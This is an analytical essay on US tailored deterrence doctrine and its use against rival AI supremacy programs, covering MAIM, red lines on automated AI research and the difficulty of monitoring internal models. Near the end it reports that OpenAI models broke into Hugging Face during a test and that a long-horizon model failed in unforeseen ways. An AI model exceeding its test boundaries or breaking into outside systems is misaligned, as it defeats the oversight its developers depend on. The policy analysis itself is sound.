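# Tailored deterrence and whether it can restrain rival AI programs

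## What tailored deterrence is and how it became US doctrine

Tailored deterrence is a US defense doctrine in which planners fit their threats, weapons, messages and promises to a particular adversary, based on what that adversary values and how it makes decisions. The Department of Defense adopted the term in 2006, when it was concerned about terrorist networks and small states with weapons of mass destruction as well as the large nuclear powers. Administrations of both parties have kept the idea.

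It is unclear whether the same method could restrain a government racing for AI supremacy, meaning a lead in artificial intelligence large enough that its holder expects lasting military, economic or political dominance over rivals. Such a lead might come from superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deterrence usually works on leaders who stand to lose more from the threatened response than they would gain by acting. A leader who believes that AI will settle which country dominates the century may value winning above almost everything else and expect ruin from coming second, so a threat that would stop most leaders might fail.

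### The basic terms

Deterring someone means persuading them not to act by convincing them that acting would leave them worse off. The United States spent the Cold War trying to deter the Soviet Union from attacking Western Europe. In *Nuclear Weapons in U.S. National Security Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, Woolf (2008) described three ways to deter an adversary. A government can threaten severe punishment, threaten to deny the adversary the benefits it seeks, or promise not to punish it if it holds back.

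Deterrence by punishment means threatening an adversary with costs. The standard example is the American threat to destroy Soviet cities in reply to a Soviet nuclear attack. Deterrence by denial means threatening an adversary with failure. Missile defenses, for example, may convince a North Korean leader that a missile fired at Tokyo would never arrive. Denial can involve quite different military tasks. In *Tailored Deterrence*, Johnson and Kelly (2014) used the term both for keeping Iraq from seizing oilfields in Saudi Arabia and for driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after it had invaded.

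An assurance is a promise not to inflict harm. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from the island. In US documents the word also covers promises to allies, such as the commitment to defend Japan.

Two related terms, dissuasion and compellence, cover acts that come before and after those that deterrence addresses. Dissuasion aims to prevent the acquisition of a threatening capability, as when one government talks another out of starting a nuclear weapons program. Compellence uses threats to make an adversary stop or undo something already under way. In January 1991 the United States and its partners threatened war to compel Iraq to pull its army out of Kuwait, but Iraq did not withdraw.

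All of these work by influencing the adversary's own decision. Dissuasion, for example, is when a government drops its plans for a reactor because it fears an air strike. Bombing the reactor would also stop the program, but without changing anyone's mind.

### Easy and difficult deterrence

American strategists have long disagreed about how much the adversary's identity matters to deterrence. In the 1960s, declared US policy implied that it mattered little. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wrote in a classified 1964 memorandum that American forces had to be able to kill a quarter of the Soviet population, about 55 million people, and destroy more than two thirds of Soviet industry. He called this standard "assured destruction". *Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris, 2025) quotes Henry Rowen, who served under McNamara, as saying that the standard was meant to give the Pentagon a reason to refuse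 the armed services and Congress when they wanted more money for strategic forces.

The deterrence theorist Keith Payne calls this way of thinking "easy" deterrence and contrasts it with a "difficult" school. Payne has served in the Pentagon and co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank. Ford's *Conceptual Challenges of “Tailoring” Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) retells the contrast. Payne counts Kenneth Waltz, Thomas Schelling, Bernard Brodie and Robert Jervis among the easy school. They held that nuclear war is so plainly ruinous that any rational leader will see the danger in much the same way, so one fairly simple combination of forces and warnings can deter every great power. Herman Kahn, Albert Wohlstetter, Colin Gray and Payne himself belong to the difficult school. They think that a leader's beliefs, temperament and state of mind shape decisions in a crisis, and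 that an outsider may not notice the decisive factor in advance.

The labels come from one side of the argument, and few people would call their own school "easy". Schelling, for one, wrote that his theory assumed rational calculation and that whether it described real behavior would have to be judged later.

Members of the difficult school argue mostly from historical cases. In 1962 Cuba's leaders apparently pressed Moscow to attack the United States even though they recognized that Cuba would probably not survive. In August 1945, after two atomic bombs, the Japanese war minister Korechika Anami still wanted to fight on as a matter of honor. Faris uses both cases to show that leaders who can reason well may still accept national destruction. The cases do show this, but not how common such leaders are, and neither Anami nor the Cubans got their way. For the opposing view, Faris cites confident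 estimates of how little retaliation is needed to deter an attack. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought in 2010 that assured retaliation against ten cities would be enough, and the former defense secretary William Perry suggested fifty Russian cities in 2020.

Part of the dispute over tailoring is about money and the number of weapons. Payne (2026), in *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, argues that a country that must threaten many different things, some of them hardened and defended, needs a larger and more varied arsenal than one that threatens only cities. Payne suspects that opponents of tailoring care more about keeping forces small than about deterring anyone. Woolf reported that some critics of the Bush administration, by contrast, asked whether tailoring was an excuse for new nuclear weapons and longer target lists. Whichever suspicion is right, it remains an open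 question whether adversaries differ in what deters them.

Ford largely agrees with the easy school about surprise nuclear attacks, since few leaders will choose suicide. He thinks it is much harder to prevent a conventional attack or to stop a war from escalating. Building a powerful AI system resembles a surprise nuclear attack even less than these do. It kills nobody by itself and has many civilian uses, and a leader need not see it as suicidal. Someone hoping to deter it can't assume that every sane leader will see the matter alike, and has to do the harder work of finding out how a particular leader sees it.

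### From the Soviet leadership to many adversaries

Americans studied how their adversaries thought long before the term "tailored deterrence" came into use. In 1951 Nathan Leites of RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military, wrote a study of how Soviet leaders made decisions. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George made a general case for studying the beliefs of individual leaders. Payne finds the idea in official nuclear guidance by 1974, in the "Schlesinger Doctrine" of Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, and again in Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in 1980.

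Recurring doubts about whether Moscow believed US threats pushed officials this way. In the 1950s the United States had promised "massive retaliation", one enormous nuclear strike in answer to any Soviet attack. Woolf recounts that once the Soviet Union could hit American cities in return, many people questioned whether Soviet leaders would take that promise seriously. By the early 1970s assured destruction faced the same doubts. Planners in that decade shifted from civilian and industrial targets toward Soviet military forces, and wrote options for limited strikes on specified sites.

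Carter's officials also reasoned from what the adversary valued. According to Payne, they concluded that Soviet leaders most valued their political control and military assets, and that the United States had to be able to destroy both. Later administrations kept this approach. In its 1988 National Security Strategy, the Reagan White House said the United States had for many years targeted the assets essential to Soviet "war-making capability and political control."

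When the Soviet Union collapsed, military planners went from facing a single adversary to facing several, none of which they knew as well. Faris traces the word "tailoring" to Payne, who gave a briefing called "Deterring Emerging Nuclear Actors?" in July 1993 at the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. That attribution needs some care, because Faris's study was published by the institute that Payne co-founded, and because General Lee Butler, the head of Strategic Command, had already used the word in a September 1992 memorandum, which Woolf quotes. Butler wanted to rename the nuclear war plan because it was turning into a set of choices "tailored to a threat environment of greater nuance and complexity". He was describing a more varied list of attack options, whereas Payne wanted planners to begin with how each opponent thinks. Both senses have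 stayed in the doctrine, and much of the later confusion about it comes from mixing them.

In December 2005 Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official, told a conference that tailored deterrence required understanding what an adversary values, having credible means to threaten it, and being able to communicate the threat. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, objected the same day in Arms Control Wonk's *New Triad 1* (2005). He wrote that Henry had left out something Schelling considered essential, the implicit promise that an adversary who complies will not be punished anyway. Lewis thought an adversary facing a much stronger United States might doubt that promise, and that better weapons would not reduce the doubt.

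The doctrine became published policy two months later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2006) listed more than thirty changes of emphasis in its preface, including a move from "one size fits all" deterrence to tailored deterrence for "rogue powers, terrorist networks and ...". The main passage, headed "Tailored Deterrence / New Triad", describes the same three classes as advanced military competitors, regional states with weapons of mass destruction, and non-state terrorist networks. The Pentagon wanted to deter the use of weapons of mass destruction, terrorist attacks "in the physical and information domains", and opportunistic aggression.

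The rest of the 2006 text is mostly about equipment. The "New Triad" of the title was a 2001 plan to combine nuclear and non-nuclear strike weapons with missile defenses and a more responsive arms industry. Under that plan, the Pentagon decided to put conventional warheads on some submarine-launched Trident missiles within two years and to cut the Minuteman III force from 500 missiles to 450. The text has little on how officials would learn what any adversary valued. It treats assurance only as something owed to allies, which is the gap Lewis had complained about.

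Military planners got a working method later the same year, in a paper called the *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept*. Faris sets out its five steps, which follow a procedure that Payne had published in 2001:

1. Specify the deterrence objective and the strategic context.
2. Assess how the adversary's decision makers weigh the matter, including what they expect to happen if they hold back.
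3. Identify the effects on that calculation that would deter them.
4. Develop and assess courses of action designed to produce those effects.
5. Carry them out, and watch how the adversary responds.

For step two, the drafters warned planners not to oversimplify an adversary's calculation or presume to understand it better than anyone realistically could.

### What gets tailored

Tailoring covers three separate jobs, and a government can do one of them well while neglecting the others.

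Tailoring threats to the actor and the situation gives the doctrine its appeal. Governments differ, and the same government may be cautious in peacetime and reckless in a war it is losing. A threat suited to deterring one act can also make another harder to deter. Suppose Washington warns North Korea that invading the South will mean the end of the regime. The warning may well prevent an invasion, but if North Korea invades anyway, the regime has nothing further to lose, and Washington has no heavier threat left to keep it from using nuclear weapons.

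Tailoring capabilities means choosing the tools to suit each adversary. The best mix may lean on missile defenses for one adversary and on nuclear forces, economic sanctions or attacks on computer networks for another. Some of these tools take decades to build, and a government has only one nuclear arsenal for all its adversaries. Ford therefore thinks that a government can tailor how it plans to use its nuclear weapons, and what it declares about them, much more readily than the arsenal itself.

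Tailoring messages means finding words and visible acts that a particular leadership will understand and believe. When China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1996, the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area, and Beijing could clearly see that the signal was meant for it. Most messages are less clearly directed at one audience. An American president's message to Iran also reaches Moscow, Pyongyang and the American public, and each may draw a different conclusion from it.

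### The later reviews and the strategy of 2026

The Obama administration kept the language. In its 2010 defense review, which Ford quotes, the Pentagon wrote that American commitments would "demand tailored approaches to deterrence" and that these required in-depth knowledge of an adversary's capabilities, values, intent and decision making.

The fullest official statements of tailored deterrence are in two Nuclear Posture Reviews, the documents in which an administration sets out its nuclear policy. The first Trump administration's 2018 review defined tailored strategies as ones that communicate the costs of aggression while taking into account how adversaries "uniquely calculate costs and risks". It had separate sections on Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, each briefly describing the adversary and proposing a way to deter it. The review also called for two additions to the arsenal to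 provide more low-yield nuclear options. Faris reads these additions as part of the same policy, since a wider choice of weapons gives a president more ways to respond to different opponents.

The Biden administration also rejected a single formula for Russia, China and North Korea, promising "country-specific strategies and plans" in its 2022 review. It made tailoring part of what it called integrated deterrence, the combined use of military force, other instruments of national power and alliances. Its stated goal was to reduce what competitors see as the "net benefits of aggression relative to restraint". Faris considers the meaning of tailoring unchanged between the two reviews, which seems right on the main points. But the 2022 wording has an advantage for the AI case. The 2018 definition focuses on the consequences of aggression, while a planner working from the 2022 wording must also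 consider how restraint looks to the adversary. Restraint may look terrible to a leader who expects the loser of an AI race to lose everything.

A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress endorsed the doctrine again in 2023, writing that tailored deterrence "holds at risk what each adversary values most". Taken literally, this means planners would threaten a rival's AI program itself if the rival's leader values AI supremacy most.

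The second Trump administration has published much less about nuclear policy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complained in March that the administration's National Defense Strategy, released in January 2026, gave nuclear posture only a handful of sentences. In the sentences the institute quoted, the administration promises a "robust and modern nuclear deterrent" and attention to "deterrence and escalation management", but does not use the word "tailored". Escalation management means keeping a conflict from growing more violent once it has started. *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that earlier strategy documents, including the 2018 review, had not explicitly used that phrase.

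The strategy treats the main adversaries differently. Its tone toward China is mild. The opening memorandum of the U.S. Department of Defense's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) promises to deter China "through strength, not confrontation", and Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) quotes a line disclaiming any aim of "dominating, humiliating, or strangling China". This is close to an assurance, meaning a promise to the adversary, and it addresses the country most likely to matter in an AI race. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, the Pentagon sees North Korea mainly as a threat to South Korea and Japan, concentrates on North Korean missiles that could reach US territory, and leaves the defense of Europe largely to the Europeans.

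Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in March 2026 that the administration would not conduct a new posture review like those of 2018 and 2022, and he praised the declaratory policy of the first Trump term, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The Pentagon has instead been running a smaller review of nuclear strategy. In August Colby described its aim as "rationally employable, limited options", which amounts to tailoring capabilities under another name (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). It is harder to tell how far officials are also tailoring deterrence to particular leaders, because Colby said that the review would stay secret, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

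People who work on nuclear policy still use the term. In March, the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) repeated the 2018 review's case for a flexible, tailored deterrent. In September, another paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) proposed the commission's six tenets, including tailored deterrence, as a standard for judging American forces. Payne went further in July, writing that the question of whether to tailor deterrence was settled and only the scale and method remained open. Payne has a stake in that verdict, but official texts from 2006 to 2023 support it as a description of stated policy.

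### How much changed in practice

Stated policy may change much more than planners' work does. Woolf concluded in 2008 that tailored deterrence changed "who" the United States would deter more than "how". Cold War planners had also studied what the adversary valued and adjusted their targets to match, and they had smaller plans for China and the Soviet Union's allies. The war plan had been turning into a "family of plans" for different contingencies since the early 1990s, before the Bush administration named the practice. Although officials pointed to new adversaries, many analysts believed that Russia alone could explain why the United States meant to keep up to 2,200 deployed warheads.

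Woolf did find one substantive change, an explicit role for nuclear weapons against states that had chemical or biological weapons but no nuclear ones. She also thought that having a workable plan of attack had taken the place of communicating a threat. Deterrence requires the adversary to know what will trigger an attack and what will avert it. The Bush administration, however, put much effort into being able to strike promptly at the start of a conflict, perhaps before the adversary had done what it was supposed to refrain from. An adversary in that position gains no safety by waiting and may hurry to act first.

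Six years later Johnson and Kelly found a different gap, between the Obama administration's National Security Strategy and the defense guidance meant to carry it out. The strategy had called for tailored approaches, but the guidance referred only in general terms to denying objectives and imposing costs, without specifying whom to deter, from what, or how. Military leaders then disagreed about the forces they needed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a force able to win wherever war broke out, while a retired head of the navy thought the same guidance supported a force of ships and aircraft with a much smaller army.

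Ford, a former assistant secretary of state who supports tailored deterrence, raises the most fundamental doubt. He writes that, ideally, the government would first work out what a given adversary most fears losing. It would then change its forces, doctrine and operational plans so that it could threaten that thing under any circumstances. Finally, it would tell the adversary explicitly that it had done so. Ford knows of no evidence that the United States has ever carried out all three steps together. He suspects that leaders have always settled for something less precise, and he thinks they had reason to, because it is hard to know an adversary well, keep up as things change and deal with several adversaries at once.

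Nuclear planning is secret, so a full case could exist without Ford knowing of it. Carter's policy toward the Soviet Union looks like the nearest candidate. His officials formed a view of what Soviet leaders prized and wrote targeting guidance to match. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the policy to the Senate in a closed hearing, and a censored transcript appeared in 1981. Neither Payne nor Ford checks that episode against the three elements. Even if it meets all three, the United States had by then studied the Soviet leadership for three decades, and it threatened armies, missiles and command posts that planners knew how to target. Officials who wanted to tailor a threat to a rival AI program would have far less time, and would first have to decide what they wanted the rival not to do.

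## Stating what a rival AI program is to be deterred from doing

Planners who follow the doctrine of tailored deterrence begin by specifying which acts they want to prevent, not just which adversary they want to deter. The United States might want to deter North Korea from invading the South, from using a nuclear weapon or from selling one to terrorists. These acts call for different threats. If Washington threatens to end the regime in response to an invasion, it can't also reserve that threat, its heaviest, for preventing nuclear use.

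"Deterring China from winning the AI race" is too vague in the same way. A country moves toward AI supremacy through thousands of separate acts, most of them legal and many carried out by private companies. Firms buy chips, build data centers, train models and use those models to help write the next ones. American planners have to decide which of these acts will bring a response, and Chinese planners have to decide the same about the United States.

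### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt at an answer is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to a rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage.

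Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the sabotage as a ladder, so that a government can start small and give its rival a chance to back down. It could start with covert interference and move up through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

They also hold that MAIM already describes the great powers' position, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage. If so, their proposals, such as clearer warnings and mutual inspections, would make an existing standoff safer. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, examined the idea a month later in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He asked why, if so much is at stake, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls.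 Perhaps no project had come close enough to alarm anyone, or perhaps the sabotage was secret. Either explanation would fit MAIM, so the claim that it already exists is hard to test.

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference between the two cases in a short formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of mounting the strike. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

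V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit of value by striking and another 1,000 if the enemy retaliates. If the strike has a nine-in-ten chance of disarming the enemy, any prize worth more than about 112 justifies an attack. If the chance is one in ten, the prize has to be worth more than 9,010. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make striking first very unattractive, so a leader can safely wait.

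The same paper argues that nothing similar protects a state that waits in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. A winner that kept control of its AI would dominate every field and leave the loser unable to retaliate, and if the winner lost control, the loser would share in the disaster.

MAIM deals with this by calling for an earlier response. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published in September 2025, describes it as preemption rather than retaliation and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. A government relying on nuclear retaliation can wait until missiles are in the air, but under MAIM it has to act before the rival's project is finished. It therefore needs to pick some earlier step as the trigger, and the case for MAIM depends on whether a suitable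 step exists.

### Deterrence, dissuasion, compellence and prevention

A state could try to stop a rival AI program from building larger clusters of chips for training, automating AI research, training a superintelligence, or using a superintelligence to coerce other states. By the definitions in US doctrine, only coercion is a matter for deterrence. The other three are ways of acquiring or improving a capability, so they are matters for dissuasion. MAIM is aimed mainly at acquisition, though its proponents call it deterrence.

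Whether an attack is labelled preemptive or preventive affects how much force a government can justify. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, explains in a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that a preemptive attack, launched because the enemy is about to strike, may be legal, but a preventive one, launched because it seems better to fight now than later, usually is not. Sabotaging a training project is preventive by this test. The 2025 proposal used that word, though Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote of preemption.

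Three RAND scholars, including Mueller, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and can count as an act of war, so sabotaging it is self-defense. If governments came to agree, training a superintelligence would count as aggression, and "deterrence" would be the right word for the threat after all. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people see it that way yet. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how norms will change. For now, though, a leader whose data center is attacked will probably feel like the victim, and many other governments are likely to agree.

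Much of the work is also already under way, so stopping it is a matter of compellence. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that leading developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate their own research. Anthropic, one of those developers, estimated that a model called Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Obeying a demand to stop means publicly giving up something valuable, usually by a deadline, whereas a leader told not to start can comply unnoticed and later deny ever having planned to. The longer governments wait to declare automated research off limits, the more they will be asking a rival to give up.

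Sabotage that succeeds without changing anyone's mind is prevention, but the same attack can also serve to deter. A leader who expects sabotage to work may never begin, in which case the threat has dissuaded by denial. A leader who begins anyway and loses a data center may build another. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. That is true of prevention, and a general fear of sabotage might discourage some projects too. But an engineer whose chips keep failing may blame the supplier, in which case the government won't know it has been warned and can't respond to the warning.

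The distinction affects how officials judge results. A preventive campaign succeeds if it delays the rival enough, whatever the rival's leader thinks. Dissuasion and compellence succeed only if the leader makes a different decision, so the leader must believe that the sabotage would work and that holding back would bring safety.

### Four possible red lines

A red line is a stated act or threshold that will trigger a threatened response. It is useful only if officials can define the act, detect it in time and tell it apart from ordinary commercial work.

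Using a superintelligence for coercion does well on all of these counts. Coercion can't be kept secret from its victim, who has to know what the coercer wants, and an ultimatum is hard to mistake for a commercial product. But the deterrent threat may come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, after which nobody could credibly threaten it.

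The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike on a large nuclear power possible, because no state could rehearse one under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, keep systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, a government could let its rival build a superintelligence and still deter the worst uses of it with the nuclear forces it already has. The case for MAIM depends on his being wrong, or at least on leaders thinking he might be. Mueller observes that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whatever it can really do.

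Training a superintelligence is much harder to define in advance. MIRI points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, even at a narrow task such as finding software flaws. A model can also improve a good deal after its main training is over. A training run that ends in superintelligence might look the same from outside as one that ends in a better coding assistant. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to a term as empty as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations.

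Large clusters are the easiest to define and see. Officials can count chips and measure electricity, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that the biggest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to put underground easily. But these data centers also serve ordinary customers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two more contributors to the Kreps volume, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but finding out what an AI data center is for might require seeing algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which neither companies nor armies want to show.

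MIRI would still draw the line here. Abecassis suggests moving it back to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, and he accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. An earlier line would make violations easier to detect, but a rival would have to give up economic growth as well as any hope of supremacy. The RAND scholars raised a related objection to MAIM, that halting a program leaves its owner about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A leader gains less by respecting a red line that covers more of the program.

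That leaves automated AI research, the line Hendrycks favors. He and his co-authors call it an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from people doing research with AI's help. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing all of the research themselves. He and Khoja consider this the most likely route to a sudden, overwhelming lead, and a likely way to lose control of the result.

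Abecassis objects that this line comes about as late as possible. The same systems that write software for customers could soon design their own successors, and a rival might have too little time to notice and respond. He also expects "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. AI's contribution to research grows with each model, and a company that only wants a better programming tool improves its AI's research ability as a side effect.

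On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after full automation. If that proves too optimistic, they say, the inspections they propose could support an earlier line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid.

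Mueller gives two reasons to keep the line vague. An explicit line lets an opponent safely do anything short of it, and leaders dislike commitments that leave them no room to maneuver. But the power grid is a weak comparison for automated research. Both sides would recognize a nationwide blackout, even if they disagreed about how bad it had to be to cross the line, while a government may be unsure whether its own companies have crossed a line on automated research. It is also unclear how much any rival wanted to cause a blackout.

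Salami slicing is also a problem for the reply on timing. If automation comes gradually, there is plenty of time to respond but no obvious moment to do it, while a sudden jump would be obvious but might leave no time. Hendrycks's line works best if automation arrives as a distinct step and superintelligence then takes months. That could happen, but a planner relying on the line would have to assume it will.

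Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was divided over whether red lines were a good way to govern it. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the underlying danger. For instance, a score on a particular test is easy to check but may be a poor indicator of whether a lab is close to runaway progress. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". The 25 were among 182 people invited, so they may not be typical, but several of them work in the labs where a red line would apply.

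Existing international statements offer little help in specifying what to deter. A declaration from a meeting of scientists in Beijing, quoted by Field and colleagues, says that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval", but a leader set on supremacy would give that approval. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign by several research groups, reports agreement on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, and lethal autonomous weapons. None of these covers a decisive national lead, although a runaway research program could fall under loss of control.

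Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest a more modest aim. They argue that even if a rival will race whatever happens, states can use threats to push it away from the most dangerous ways of racing and toward safer ones. This seems the easiest demand for me-too leaders to accept, because it leaves them free to keep competing. But if fully automated research is by far the fastest route, a leader who gives it up may lose the lead too, and will want to know that the other side has also given it up.

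### How much a rival can see

A well-chosen red line is still useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the United States and China are likely to misjudge whether the other has crossed one. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough and do nothing.

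Arnold gives four reasons why a rival's AI progress is hard to monitor. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones and surprised many American officials. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies or inspectors to detect. The work is spread over many sites, with at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models. Watching a rival means spying on it, and the rival may think the spies are stealing its research, which is sometimes true. Each side also has a motive to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced than it is.

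Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, frightened governments would still misread each other and might attack sooner, whereas warnings and inspections would give them better information. This is persuasive as a comparison with an unmanaged race. But false alarms do particular damage to a strategy of threats, because a leader who holds back and is attacked anyway learns that there is nothing to gain by holding back.

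Abecassis found another problem with the plan for getting better information. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, but a government needs to see violations to make that threat credible, and it may not be able to see them without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to start with ordinary espionage and develop into agreed verification. That is a reasonable answer if espionage and public sources already reveal enough to start the process.

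The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders have limited knowledge of how developers build and use most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. Those models matter most because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains, a company's strongest internal systems can speed up its research and so help determine what it releases later and how soon. These internal systems would carry out the automated research that Hendrycks wants to prevent.

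OpenAI has released limited information about such models. In February 2026, it reported in *Our First Proof submissions* that it had run an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model for long tasks that OpenAI had given to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, the company announced that a then-unreleased model had solved problems that had been open for at least a decade.

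The public learned of another model by accident. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that should have stayed inside the company. OpenAI later said that one of them was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, Gizmodo reported.

Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025 that commercial pressure would keep breakthroughs fairly visible. The prototype does not fit that assumption, but the August announcement does, because OpenAI advertised the model's abilities before anyone could buy it. A foreign government can also learn from these disclosures that stronger models exist, but not how much of the company's research they carry out. It would need to know this to enforce a line at automated research.

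AI programs may become more secretive. Among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. They cited the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power as reasons. Others expected investors' demand for revenue to push companies toward releasing them.

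New laws will help domestic regulators more than foreign governments. California requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks them to describe how they use models in development. Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what companies should disclose about internal models. They propose disclosing details that would be very useful for monitoring automated research, such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. But they would have companies give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors in confidence, partly because publishing them could spur competitors to go faster.

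Intelligence services can presumably see more than the public. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as remarkably lax, and Arnold agrees about American ones, which suggests that Beijing may have a fair view of American progress. Arnold thinks Washington has a harder time tracking Chinese progress. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, but they work closely with a state that can demand their help at any time and faces few limits on hunting for spies. American intelligence had given senior officials little warning of what DeepSeek could do, even though DeepSeek published its model for anyone to download.

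## Finding out who decides and what AI supremacy means to them

American planners who want to stop China from fully automating its AI research need to know who in China could order or forbid that step, and what that person would hope to gain. Chinese planners need to know the same about the United States. Under tailored deterrence, planners profile the rival leadership before choosing any threat, because threatening something a leader hardly cares about will accomplish little.

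### The profile

A profile describes what the leaders value, how their country's history and culture formed those values, and what dealings they have had with the United States. For the decision at hand, planners also ask what the leaders want, how much they think is at stake, how much risk they will accept, and what else they could do. They ask how much latitude the leaders have, because a ruler who wants to back down may be unable to do so and stay in office. They also ask what the leaders believe about American aims, and those beliefs may be largely wrong.

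Confidence in winning is another trait to look for. Faris quotes Henry Kissinger, who wrote in the 1950s that a side with faith that it will win will run greater risks than one that mainly wants to keep what it has. Kissinger was thinking of war, but a leader who is sure of winning an AI race may dismiss threats in the same way.

In 2007 a team working for US Strategic Command turned such questions into a planning tool, the Deterrence Analysis and Planning Support Environment (DAPSE). Well over a hundred people from government, industry and universities contributed to the 120-day project (Chesser 2007, *Deterrence in the 21st Century*). Starting from a commander's guidance about the act to be deterred, the user first identifies the "decision unit", meaning whoever "can commit the resources of the focal political entity without reversal". This may be one ruler, a group or a coalition. If it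 has several members, the user also notes which of them dominate.

The second step is to work out the decision unit's interests, what it sees as its options, and what it expects the United States and others to do. Users then enter the answers in a matrix that ranks the possible outcomes as the adversary would. DAPSE's designers treated who the decision maker was as a fact anyone could check, but they expected users to spend a long time working out interests with specialists' help, because interests were a matter of perception. In an AI race, even the decision maker's identity is debatable, because private companies run most of the projects.

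Advocates of tailoring have generally expected major powers to be easier to deter than small hostile states or terrorist groups. Major powers tend to be more cautious, usually see the stakes as about equal on both sides, and have less reason to fear that the United States will overthrow their governments. That last reason may not hold in an AI race. If losing means living under a rival's domination, the leader of a major power has as much to fear as the dictator of a small state who expects an invasion.

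### Why a leader might want supremacy

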